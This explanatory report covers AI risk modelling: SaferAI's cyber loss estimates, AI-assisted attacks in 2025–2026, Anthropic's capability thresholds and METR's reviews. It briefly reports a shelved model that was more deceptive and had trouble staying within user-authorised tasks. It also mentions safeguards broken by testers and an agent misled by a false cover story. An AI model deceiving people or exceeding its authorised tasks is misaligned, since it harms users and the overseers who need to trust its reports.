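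Developers' safety policies still base decisions about when to add safeguards mainly on a model's abilities. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares what these policies say about cyberattacks. Many use words such as "meaningful" or "significant" without defining them, and it is often unclear whether the imagined attacker is a novice or an expert. Few give numbers. OpenAI once proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key tasks, but later dropped the figure.

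### Six steps from a score to a loss in dollars

The research organisation SaferAI has adapted methods from nuclear safety and other industries to estimate losses directly. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe how to build a risk model, meaning an explicit account of the steps from a hazard to a harm. For deliberate attacks, the calculation has four factors:

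expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

This is the same calculation as in the fake invoice example, except that the number of attempts is split into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes, because AI can attract new attackers as well as speed up existing ones.

The first step is to choose scenarios. The team's lists of attackers, targets and types of attack can be combined in 560 ways, but most of these are unrealistic, rare or repetitive, so the team kept nine for cyber risk. They range from amateurs sending phishing emails, which trick people into giving away money or passwords, to espionage by the most capable states. Several involve ransomware, where criminals lock up an organisation's data and demand payment.

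Next, the team divides each attack into steps, using a public catalogue called MITRE ATT&CK. Experts estimate the probability that each step works, assuming the previous step has worked. An attack counts as successful only if every step works, so its probability of success is the product of these estimates. Finer steps are easier to estimate individually, but they make it easier to overlook a route that an expert's overall judgement would have included.

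The third step is to estimate a baseline, the risk before attackers had useful AI. The estimate draws on past cases, government figures and security companies' reports, and an outside expert reviews it. To test the review, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three. That is encouraging, though he was the only person tested.

Fourth, the team picks indicators of what an AI can do. It chose Cybench and BountyBench from 24 benchmarks, partly because their tasks are fairly realistic and the best models were still far from solving all of them. Neither benchmark tests persuasion, so for phishing the estimators had to infer how well an AI deceives people from how well it solves technical problems.

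The fifth step is to estimate uplift, which is how much more attackers achieve with the AI than with other available means. Experts consider one benchmark task at a time and estimate how many groups would attack, or how often a given step would succeed, if that task were the hardest an AI could solve. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. They discuss their answers as a group and then answer again. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. A single scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, so they covered only one, ransomware against small firms. For the other eight scenarios, the team instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different invented experts.

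Finally, a computer fits a probability distribution to each answer. It then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for every factor, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. The result is a range of possible losses, which the team can use to estimate, for example, how likely the expected yearly loss is to exceed $1 billion. Each repetition uses only one expert's answers, so that one person's pessimism about the number of attackers isn't combined with another's optimism about the damage.

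### A small example

All the numbers here are invented. Suppose an attack has three steps.

| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 200 | 250 | × 1.25 |
| Attempts per group each year | 10 | 12 | × 1.2 |
| Step 1 succeeds | 50% | 60% | |
| Step 2 succeeds | 40% | 50% | |
| Step 3 succeeds | 25% | 25% | |
| Whole attack succeeds | 5% | 7.5% | × 1.5 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | × 1.1 |
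| **Expected yearly loss** | **$20 million** | **$49.5 million** | **× 2.5** |

None of the four factors rises by more than half, yet the loss is about two and a half times as large. A defender can also use the table to decide where to spend money. AI doesn't help with the third step, so a measure that halved that step's success rate would probably keep working as AI improved. It would also bring the loss back down to about $25 million.

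So far the example uses only best guesses. Suppose an expert thinks there will most likely be 250 groups, but that the number could be as low as 200 or as high as 600. SaferAI's method uses a distribution whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

which gives 300 groups here instead of 250, and raises the expected loss to $59.4 million. The expert's best guess hasn't changed. The increase comes entirely from the possibility that the number is much higher, so how wide a range the experts give can matter as much as their best guesses.

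### The published estimates

Murray and colleagues estimated that the AI available in autumn 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for phishing by amateurs. An AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks would raise the risk considerably further. AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, and none of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios. The estimated increase in successful ransomware attacks was much larger for small firms than for large ones.

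Oddly, AI appeared to reduce the risk in the two exceptions, espionage by top-level states and ransomware against large companies. Claude's explanation for these estimates was that current AI tools would get in such attackers' way and sometimes mislead them. But the team also found a statistical cause, since Claude's ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. In the example above, changing the range from 200–600 groups to 200–300 would cut the mean from 300 to 250 without changing the best guess. Part of the reported decrease, and perhaps most of it, is therefore an artefact.

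Claude's estimates could be compared with those of human experts in only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. Their probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average, but Claude's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiplied, the experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was in places more than ten times Claude's. If the experts were right, the other eight scenarios probably understate the effect of AI.

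The experts' estimates may be wrong. Experts should be less confident in estimates that are far from everyone else's, but the correlation between that distance and their uncertainty ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, so some hardly adjusted their confidence. One person's estimate for a world with AI was a third of the baseline without it, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that critics can point to the estimates they dispute, which is hard when a report only calls a risk "high".

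### The Bayesian network approach

Jackson and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, instead want to determine whether the risk exceeds what society should accept. They propose a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is a variable with several possible states and each arrow shows that one variable affects the probabilities of another. In their sketch for phishing, one node is how well AI writes, another is how good the email filters are, and the last is whether an employee opens a malicious email.

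Such a network can also work backwards from an observation to its likely cause. For example, suppose AI wrote 30% of the phishing emails a company receives, and employees open 20% of those and 10% of the rest. Of every 100 phishing emails, they open 13, of which AI wrote 6. If an employee has opened one, the probability that AI wrote it is therefore 6 ÷ 13, or 46%. When new evidence arrives about any node, the computer updates the probabilities for all the others in the same way.

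SaferAI's models are technically Bayesian networks too, but the team simplified them to calculate the total loss, and the models can't be used to answer arbitrary backward questions. They also leave out how defenders might use AI. Jackson and colleagues include defences from the start, and the evidence they collected on phishing shows that considering only attacks or only defences would be misleading. In one experiment, AI-written personalised emails got 54% of recipients to click, as many as emails by human experts and far more than the 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same study, an AI model recognised 97% of phishing emails with no false alarms.

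However, this network has no numbers in it yet. Jackson and colleagues found plenty of reports to draw on but no standard way to turn them into probabilities. For example, an industry group counted 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, about four times as many as in the same quarter of 2020. Part of that growth may be due to AI, but the period starts more than two years before ChatGPT was released. Much of the data also comes from security companies, which have products to sell.

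Networks also grow quickly. If ten yes-or-no variables affect one node, someone must supply probabilities for 1,024 combinations. Even a complete network could not determine how much risk is too much, which Jackson and colleagues regard as a question for society.

### Problems that both approaches share

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) lists what remains unsolved. Members of the two teams wrote it after meeting with other specialists at a workshop of 22 experts.

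Most current models treat their parameters as independent. Checking every pair for a relationship soon becomes impractical, since a model with 5 parameters has 10 pairs and one with 10 parameters has 45. But the assumption is rarely justified, because an AI that is good at one step of an attack tends to be good at others. SaferAI reduces the problem by tying several estimates to the same benchmark, but it doesn't link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although a higher chance of success presumably attracts more attackers. Suppose there are either 100 or 300 attempts, and either 2% or 6% of them succeed, with each value equally likely. If the two factors are independent, the expected number of successes is 8. If the higher number of attempts always comes with the higher success rate, it is 10. The error grows when more factors rise and fall together.

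Feedback between attack and defence is harder to account for. A risk model usually describes one attack against one set of defences, but attackers and defenders adapt to one another, sometimes during a single attack. Standard Bayesian networks cannot contain loops, so they cannot directly represent an attack and a defence that each change the other. Modellers can add a separate copy of each variable for every month, but then they have many more parameters to estimate. They can also keep the model simple and rebuild it often, though workshop participants doubted that the field has enough people to keep up.

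Benchmarks also stop being useful once an AI solves every task, because a better AI gets the same score and a risk model that depends on the score can't distinguish them. SaferAI deliberately chose benchmarks on which AIs could still improve, but its estimates only go up to an AI that solves the hardest task. To estimate the risk from a more capable AI, someone has to find harder tasks and ask the experts again.

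The fourth problem will get worse even if AI stops improving. Uplift is measured against attacks that don't use AI, and these are becoming hard to identify because outsiders can't see how criminals use AI. If an analyst in 2027 uses losses from 2026 as the baseline, the estimated uplift will be too low because AI will already have contributed to those losses. Eventually, the only way to measure uplift may be to recruit volunteers and give AI to half of them, but such a trial couldn't include foreign intelligence services.

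Jackson and colleagues also worry about using AI to estimate the dangers of AI. In SaferAI's study, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied most of the uplift estimates, and its own Cybench result set the baseline for current ability. Nothing suggests deliberate distortion, but a blind spot in the model could affect both its Cybench result and its uplift estimates.

The workshop's most practical suggestion is to build several models with different assumptions and compare them. Two models might produce estimates of total losses that differ tenfold but still rank two safeguards in the same order by how much harm they prevent. That ranking may be all a company needs to decide which one to buy.

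### Attacks and outages in 2025 and 2026

AI developers have published some of the most detailed accounts of AI-assisted attacks. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal with limited technical skills who had used its coding agent to extort 17 organisations in one month, with demands of up to $500,000. Three months later it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had let AI carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign against technology companies and government agencies. Jackson and colleagues call the espionage campaign a turning point, because people had directed the earlier operation much more closely.

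Like incident databases, these reports prove that such attacks can happen but are poor evidence of how often they do, because each company sees only its own users and catches only some of the attackers among them.

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial models. The NCSC saw the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent but otherwise not new, and thought ordinary good security would have stopped nearly all of them.

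Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That daily rate was more than seven times the rate in spring, when the regulator received fewer than 200 reports a month. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. The number of reports may exceed the number of break-ins, because a single break-in at a shared supplier could lead many companies to file reports.

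Between 11 and 17 November, a series of failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. The government and the companies found no sign of a cyberattack or of a connection between the failures, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage. But *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) describes an indirect link to AI. AI has been finding so many software flaws that organisations are hurrying to repair them, and a hurried repair can break something else. The US director of national intelligence said this caused the National Security Agency's outage.

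A defence can therefore create a new risk, which neither team's model includes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a repair prevents a 0.5% chance of a $5 million break-in, an expected saving of $25,000. If careful testing leaves a 1% chance that the repair causes a $1 million outage, the expected cost is $10,000 and the repair is worthwhile. If rushing the tests raises that chance to 3%, the expected cost is $30,000 and the organisation would do better to leave the flaw alone. Waiting for tests is also risky, since attackers may find the flaw first.

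### Which estimates the events can check

The events fit the general direction of SaferAI's estimates, since attacks are increasing. The NCSC's remark that the attacks are familiar supports the team's decision to model common types of attack instead of inventing new ones.

The espionage estimate looks less accurate. The model estimated that AI reduced the expected harm that autumn, but if the Chinese group belongs in the top category of attackers, at least one such group found AI very useful at the time. A single campaign can't refute an estimate of an average, but this one contradicts the reasoning that AI would mostly hinder skilled attackers.

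SaferAI's models assume that attackers already have unrestricted access to the AI, so only a better benchmark score can change the result. The NCSC largely described a change in price and access, which would leave SaferAI's estimate unchanged, however good its numbers were. Jackson and colleagues' network could account for such a change more easily, since they suggest the availability of AI tools as one of its variables.

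Most of the individual estimates remain untested. Neither Britain's description nor Japan's count includes the number of attackers, and nobody counts failed attempts, so the success rate is unknown. Breach reports don't give total damage in dollars. It is also unclear how much of the rise would have happened without AI. The attacks of autumn 2026 involved newer models than those SaferAI assessed a year earlier, so even a precise figure for losses would not show whether the estimates were right for 2025.

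Murray and colleagues reasonably propose that a model be re-examined if it predicts a tenfold increase in damage but yearly losses hardly change. This comparison requires loss figures collected in the same way every year.

### Whether safety can be a property of a model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think much of the effort to measure and restrict models is misdirected. In March 2024 they published *AI safety is not a model property*, which uses phishing as its first example. They had found in their own small tests that AI can write persuasive emails tailored to a particular person. But they point out that a phishing email is just a regular email. It might remind someone of an urgent deadline at work, as honest emails often do.

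As with the letter about a supplier's new bank account, the harm depends on who sends the email and why. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the model can't reliably decide whether to help because it doesn't have that information. They distinguish this from "jailbreaking", in which a user tricks a model into breaking its rules. Developers might one day prevent jailbreaks, but asking for a polite email doesn't break any rule. They liken a model that can't be misused to a computer that can't be used for bad things (quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, 2024).

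*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a powerful but ordinary technology, like electricity. It concludes that the main defences against misuse belong where attackers use the output, which for phishing means email services and the recipient's own computer. The essay accepts that safeguards in models can slow down casual attackers, but it rejects giving a model more personal information to help it judge a user's intentions, because this would create a new store of data to steal. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later exchange with a critic, adds that relying on keeping AI out of the wrong hands is brittle, since everything then depends on a single chokepoint.

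One reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but objects to their blanket conclusion. It argues that some protections work best in the model and others in the product or the place where people use it, and that choosing between them takes care. This hardly contradicts their view of phishing. The objection matters more for outputs that are harmful whoever asks for them, and Narayanan and Kapoor make some exceptions of this kind themselves.

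A stronger reply is that the company running a model has much more information than the model has when it processes a single request. The company can see that an account has asked for 4,000 urgent emails to 4,000 strangers, or that the account shares a credit card with one banned last week. Anthropic's 2025 reports show that such monitoring can catch serious attackers, though it caught the extortionist only after 17 organisations had become victims. Because the monitoring is part of the company's service rather than the model, it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a model alone can't be safe, but it weakens their advice to put the main defences at the receiving end.

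Agents are a bigger difficulty for the 2024 argument. A model that writes one email contributes a small part of an attack, but when an agent does 80–90% of the work, stopping it prevents most of the attack. The agent also has far more context, because its record shows which systems it has entered and what it has copied. That record can still be misleading, because companies pay security testers to break into their systems, and a tester's agent would take many of the same steps as a thief's. The extortionist of 2025 gave the AI a false cover story. An agent would have to verify that the systems' owner had given permission, which is easier for a service that checks its customers' identities than for the model itself.

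AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* goes further and disputes several assumptions of the 2025 essay, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can manage the risk by controlling AI systems without also giving them the right goals. The speed of change matters especially for cyber defence. Protecting the target may be sensible in principle, but if attackers get better tools every few months, a small company that updates its computers once a year can't keep up.

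The evidence from 2026 partly supports each side. The NCSC's judgement that good security would have stopped nearly all the attacks is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted, as is some attackers' use of open models, which no company can monitor. But other attackers bought resold access to commercial models, which suggests that those models were worth having and that restrictions on them were at least an obstacle. Safeguards also vary widely in quality. In July 2026, testers attacked the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. Those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but the testers broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each.

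Attackers can choose a model with weak safeguards, so one careful developer reduces the total risk only a little unless its model is much more capable than the alternatives. In that case, its safeguards and monitoring can give everyone else time to repair their systems. The November outages suggest that this time is valuable, because organisations make mistakes when they have to repair everything at once.

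## Anthropic's risk thresholds for biological weapons and AI-run research

For the most extreme harms, developers can't wait for the loss figures that cyber risk models require, because the first event could be a catastrophe. They rely instead on *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. Several developers have such policies, and signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models are expected to have one. Anthropic's policy is among the oldest. One of its thresholds concerns help with biological weapons and led the company to add safeguards in May 2025. Another concerns AI that speeds up AI research, and Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met this threshold.

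### How a threshold works

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and is the ninth in less than three years. It contains four thresholds:

| Threshold | Ability |
|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Significantly helping people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage |
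| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Replacing the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Carrying out sabotage, in a place where people rely heavily on AI, that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research | Fully automating or dramatically speeding up the work of large, top-tier research teams |

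Setting a risk threshold requires naming an ability and deciding what evidence counts, what happens when a model reaches the threshold, who makes the judgement and when to repeat it.

Anthropic does not set a fixed standard that the evidence must meet. Its staff combine their own tests with outsiders' tests and anything else they consider relevant, and write up the results in a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, approve the report and decide whether development and release can continue. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, normally hear of the decision afterwards. They must approve it only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the dangers that other companies' models already pose. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an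 extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of deciding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway research.

The safeguards differ by threshold. For non-novel weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain what it calls ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers that detect and block dangerous conversations, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the classifiers, and security against theft of the model.

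Earlier versions worked differently:

| | October 2024 to February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must argue | The model is far enough below the threshold, or has the required safeguards | How much risk remains after safeguards, and why the benefits justify it |
| What crossing a threshold leads to | Required safeguards, without which Anthropic would not train or release the model | Safeguards that Anthropic plans for itself, and stricter ones it recommends to the whole industry |
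| When to reassess | After a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better methods) or six months of other improvements | Every three to six months, plus the extra analyses |

The most important change is in the middle row. Anthropic used to promise adequate safeguards whatever its competitors did. It now says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own, because if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. It still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that it is well ahead, or if all its competitors with such models have strong safeguards and it does not.

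The argument is partly right, since total risk depends on every developer. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, nobody pauses. Anthropic also judges for itself whether the conditions for a delay are met, and admits it will often lack the information to know.

### The biological threshold

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, the first time it had used them. The company had not established that the model could help a novice build a weapon. But its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since revised, allowed release without those protections only if a model was far enough from the threshold, and staff could no longer show that it was. That rule made uncertainty a reason to add safeguards, whereas a rule that required proof of danger would have allowed the model's release without them.

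One reason for the uncertainty was a small experiment that Anthropic described in the model's system card, the safety document it publishes with a release. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. That is an uplift of about 2.5 times, but the experiment scored only written plans, and acquiring a weapon takes much more than a good plan.

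On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic (2026) also narrowed the standard's security requirements so that they no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the biological danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, which is more likely to happen through a trick that works on the public product than through a stolen model. This is plausible, but the timing is awkward because Anthropic relaxed the requirement about a week before it had to meet it.

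When Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it was treating that model as having reached the threshold for non-novel weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, a more capable model, had not crossed the threshold for novel ones. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

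Anthropic has changed the threshold that Mythos 5.2 stayed below. When Anthropic introduced a second weapons threshold in March 2025, it referred to help for moderately resourced state programmes. Since May 2026, the test has been whether a model can replace scarce experts. Findings of "not crossed" from 2025 and November 2026 are therefore based on different criteria, and comparing them shows little about how fast the danger is growing.

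### A trial in a real laboratory

The best evidence on whether AI helps novices with the physical work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). From June to August 2025, 153 novices attempted a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory. About half, chosen at random, could use AI models and the internet, while the rest could use only the internet.

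Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The difference is far from statistically significant.

The secondary results look slightly better for AI. The group with AI had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was significant either. The clearest difference was on a task that 69% completed with AI and 55% without it, a gap that chance alone would produce about 6% of the time. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (a large help). People with AI also probably got further through the tasks they didn't finish.

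With only nine completions in total, the trial could easily have missed a large effect, so it doesn't show that AI was useless. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference less than a third of the time.

AI improved the written plans in Anthropic's experiment much more clearly than it improved the hands-on work measured here. A developer that tested only plans would probably overestimate the uplift to novices, at least with the models of 2025. Anthropic may have added its safeguards before they were needed, but a precautionary rule is meant to work that way some of the time.

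We can't infer much from this about Opus 5.5 or Mythos 5.2, which are far more capable than any model available in mid-2025. Many more people also now have long experience working with AI. A newer model might help with the steps where the novices got stuck, but we can't extrapolate from a trial that tested only one generation. A trial of novices also has almost no bearing on the threshold for novel weapons, which concerns well-funded teams with trained staff.

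Repeating the study with current models would be worth the money, but like NIST's pilot, it would probably cover outdated models by the time it was published. Researchers could shorten the delay by keeping a laboratory, a set of harmless tasks and a pool of volunteers ready, so that each new generation of models needed only a new round of testing.

### When research counts as dramatically faster

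Anthropic worries about automated research because it could make all the other dangers arrive sooner. If each generation of AI builds a better one, there may be little time to develop safeguards between generations.

Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It will also consider the threshold met if AI progress is running, or Anthropic expects it to run, at double the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to the research, provided that automation is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

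Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding standard. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At twice the rate, they would make two years of progress in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling every researcher's productivity would not necessarily achieve this, because researchers also wait for computers, and some ideas fail however quickly people try them.

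Anthropic has rewritten this definition twice since February 2026. In April it clarified that it meant progress in the models' abilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if progress stayed at its usual pace only because AI was making up for a slowdown elsewhere. The July change fits the aim of detecting a runaway process, and Anthropic published its reason, adding that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But both changes ruled out readings under which the company might have crossed the threshold sooner, and it made the second when its own estimates were already close to the threshold.

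Tests had meanwhile stopped giving clear answers. In February, Anthropic admitted that ruling out that a model had reached its earlier research threshold required more subjective judgement than it would like. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found that it could no longer put an upper limit on the model's ability. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had become too easy, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

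### What the August report left out

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, rated the risk from automated research as low. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into its products and systems. It believed AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

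METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is literally true of 1.97, but few readers would guess from it how close Anthropic was to the threshold. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

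METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

It was METR's second complaint of this kind. In its review of the February report, METR (2026) had agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but only because other evidence had appeared since. It found the report's own evidence inadequate. Part of that evidence was a staff survey with too few people and questions that were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". That error would hardly matter in a large survey, but this one was small and Anthropic was using it to argue that its own product was safe.

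### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR then did a much deeper study, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work. It did not try out any unreleased models itself.

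The part of the evidence that METR could publish rests mainly on an index that combines the scores from many benchmarks. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models had climbed this index since October 2025 with how fast they climbed between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
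| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of the team, using unpublished evidence too | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The second row gives a better idea of the overall uncertainty, because most of those alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later pace look more impressive.

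Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Including unreleased internal models makes a lasting acceleration look much more likely. Outsiders who track product launches therefore lack some of the data they most need.

A faster pace would not count towards the threshold if it came from more computers or staff. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that this estimate was tentative and that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the causes, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest. In informal polls, staff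 felt that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. If so, most of that speedup does not lead to faster improvement in the finished models, perhaps because people wait for training runs or pursue ideas that don't work.

Readers can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the evaluators' conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is both a safety concern and a commercial one, and outsiders cannot separate the two. METR was able to say where the redactions mattered, but it warned that readers would have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

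### Declaring a threshold met on a forecast

The next day, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had not taken part in the study or seen the redacted evidence. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended its prospectus again to say that it had met the threshold. The company based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

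A day earlier, Anthropic had judged in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

There is a good case for acting on a forecast here rather than waiting for proof. Suppose an index of ability normally rises 10 points a year and AI doubles the pace. After three months the index has risen 5 points instead of 2.5, and one unusually good model could account for the difference. After a year it has risen 20 points instead of 10, which is much more convincing, but by then the company has made two years of progress and may have used it to speed up further. Even after eleven weeks of privileged access, METR's main interval runs from well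 below a doubling to well above it, so a doubling remains unproven.

A company can forecast whatever suits it, and nobody can show that it was wrong unless it publishes how much progress it expects and by when. Anthropic also has more than one motive for disclosing the risk in a prospectus. Misleading investors is illegal, which gives the company a strong reason to disclose it. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the same filing as making automated research the core of the business plan, so the warning is also good news for prospective investors.

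The amount of evidence required should depend on the action it would trigger. A reasonable forecast is enough to justify keeping complete records of AI development and using AI to search them for sabotage, because these measures are a small burden compared with the harm of introducing them too late. Halting development would be a much greater burden and would need stronger evidence.

In this case, the threshold mostly triggers the less burdensome kind of step. Anthropic's plan consists of ambitious security projects, comprehensive records, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, better attacks on its own safeguards, and Risk Reports that an outside expert reviews. It includes a pause only if one of the conditions about competitors holds.

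Even the outside review may not be guaranteed. Anthropic's policy commits it to a full outside review whenever a significantly redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. Anthropic has said that the company met the threshold but that Mythos 5.2 did not, so on a narrow reading, there may not yet be a model that qualifies. It would be strange if Anthropic relied on that reading for its next report, due by mid-February 2027, but the policy should not leave the question open.

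### Grading one's own work

A developer knows far more about its models than anyone else, so some self-assessment is unavoidable. The August report also shows that self-assessment can be candid. Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model that it has no plans to sell, and raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI from very low to low. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been sceptical of such reports but changed his mind because the company revealed much alarming information that it didn't have to.

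Borderline judgements, such as whether to describe 1.97 as "not yet 2", are a problem because the people making them also want to release the model. That can affect the wording even if they are honest.

METR's independence has limits too. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it worked largely from information that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. Anthropic could veto publication of a review the following month, as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses. It didn't use the veto or redact anything. But an evaluator that depends on a company for access has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if the company doesn't pay it.

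The terms improved in the November study, in which METR controlled its methods and conclusions. Under the current policy, reviewers and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships there, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. The process still lacks someone who can see the redacted evidence without Anthropic's permission. A regulator or a parliamentary committee could do this and keep the commercial secrets confidential. Even so, outside review has clearly been worthwhile, because without METR the public would still have only the August wording.

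### OpenAI's decision not to release a model

A few weeks before METR's study appeared, OpenAI dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 28 September 2026). Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety work, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks that users had authorised.

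Anthropic's announcement was about what AI can do, while OpenAI's decision was about how one model behaved. A model's capability doesn't determine whether it behaves well or lies, so developers need to test both capability and behavior. OpenAI's decision also had an obvious downside, whereas Anthropic's announcement doesn't seem to have delayed any product.

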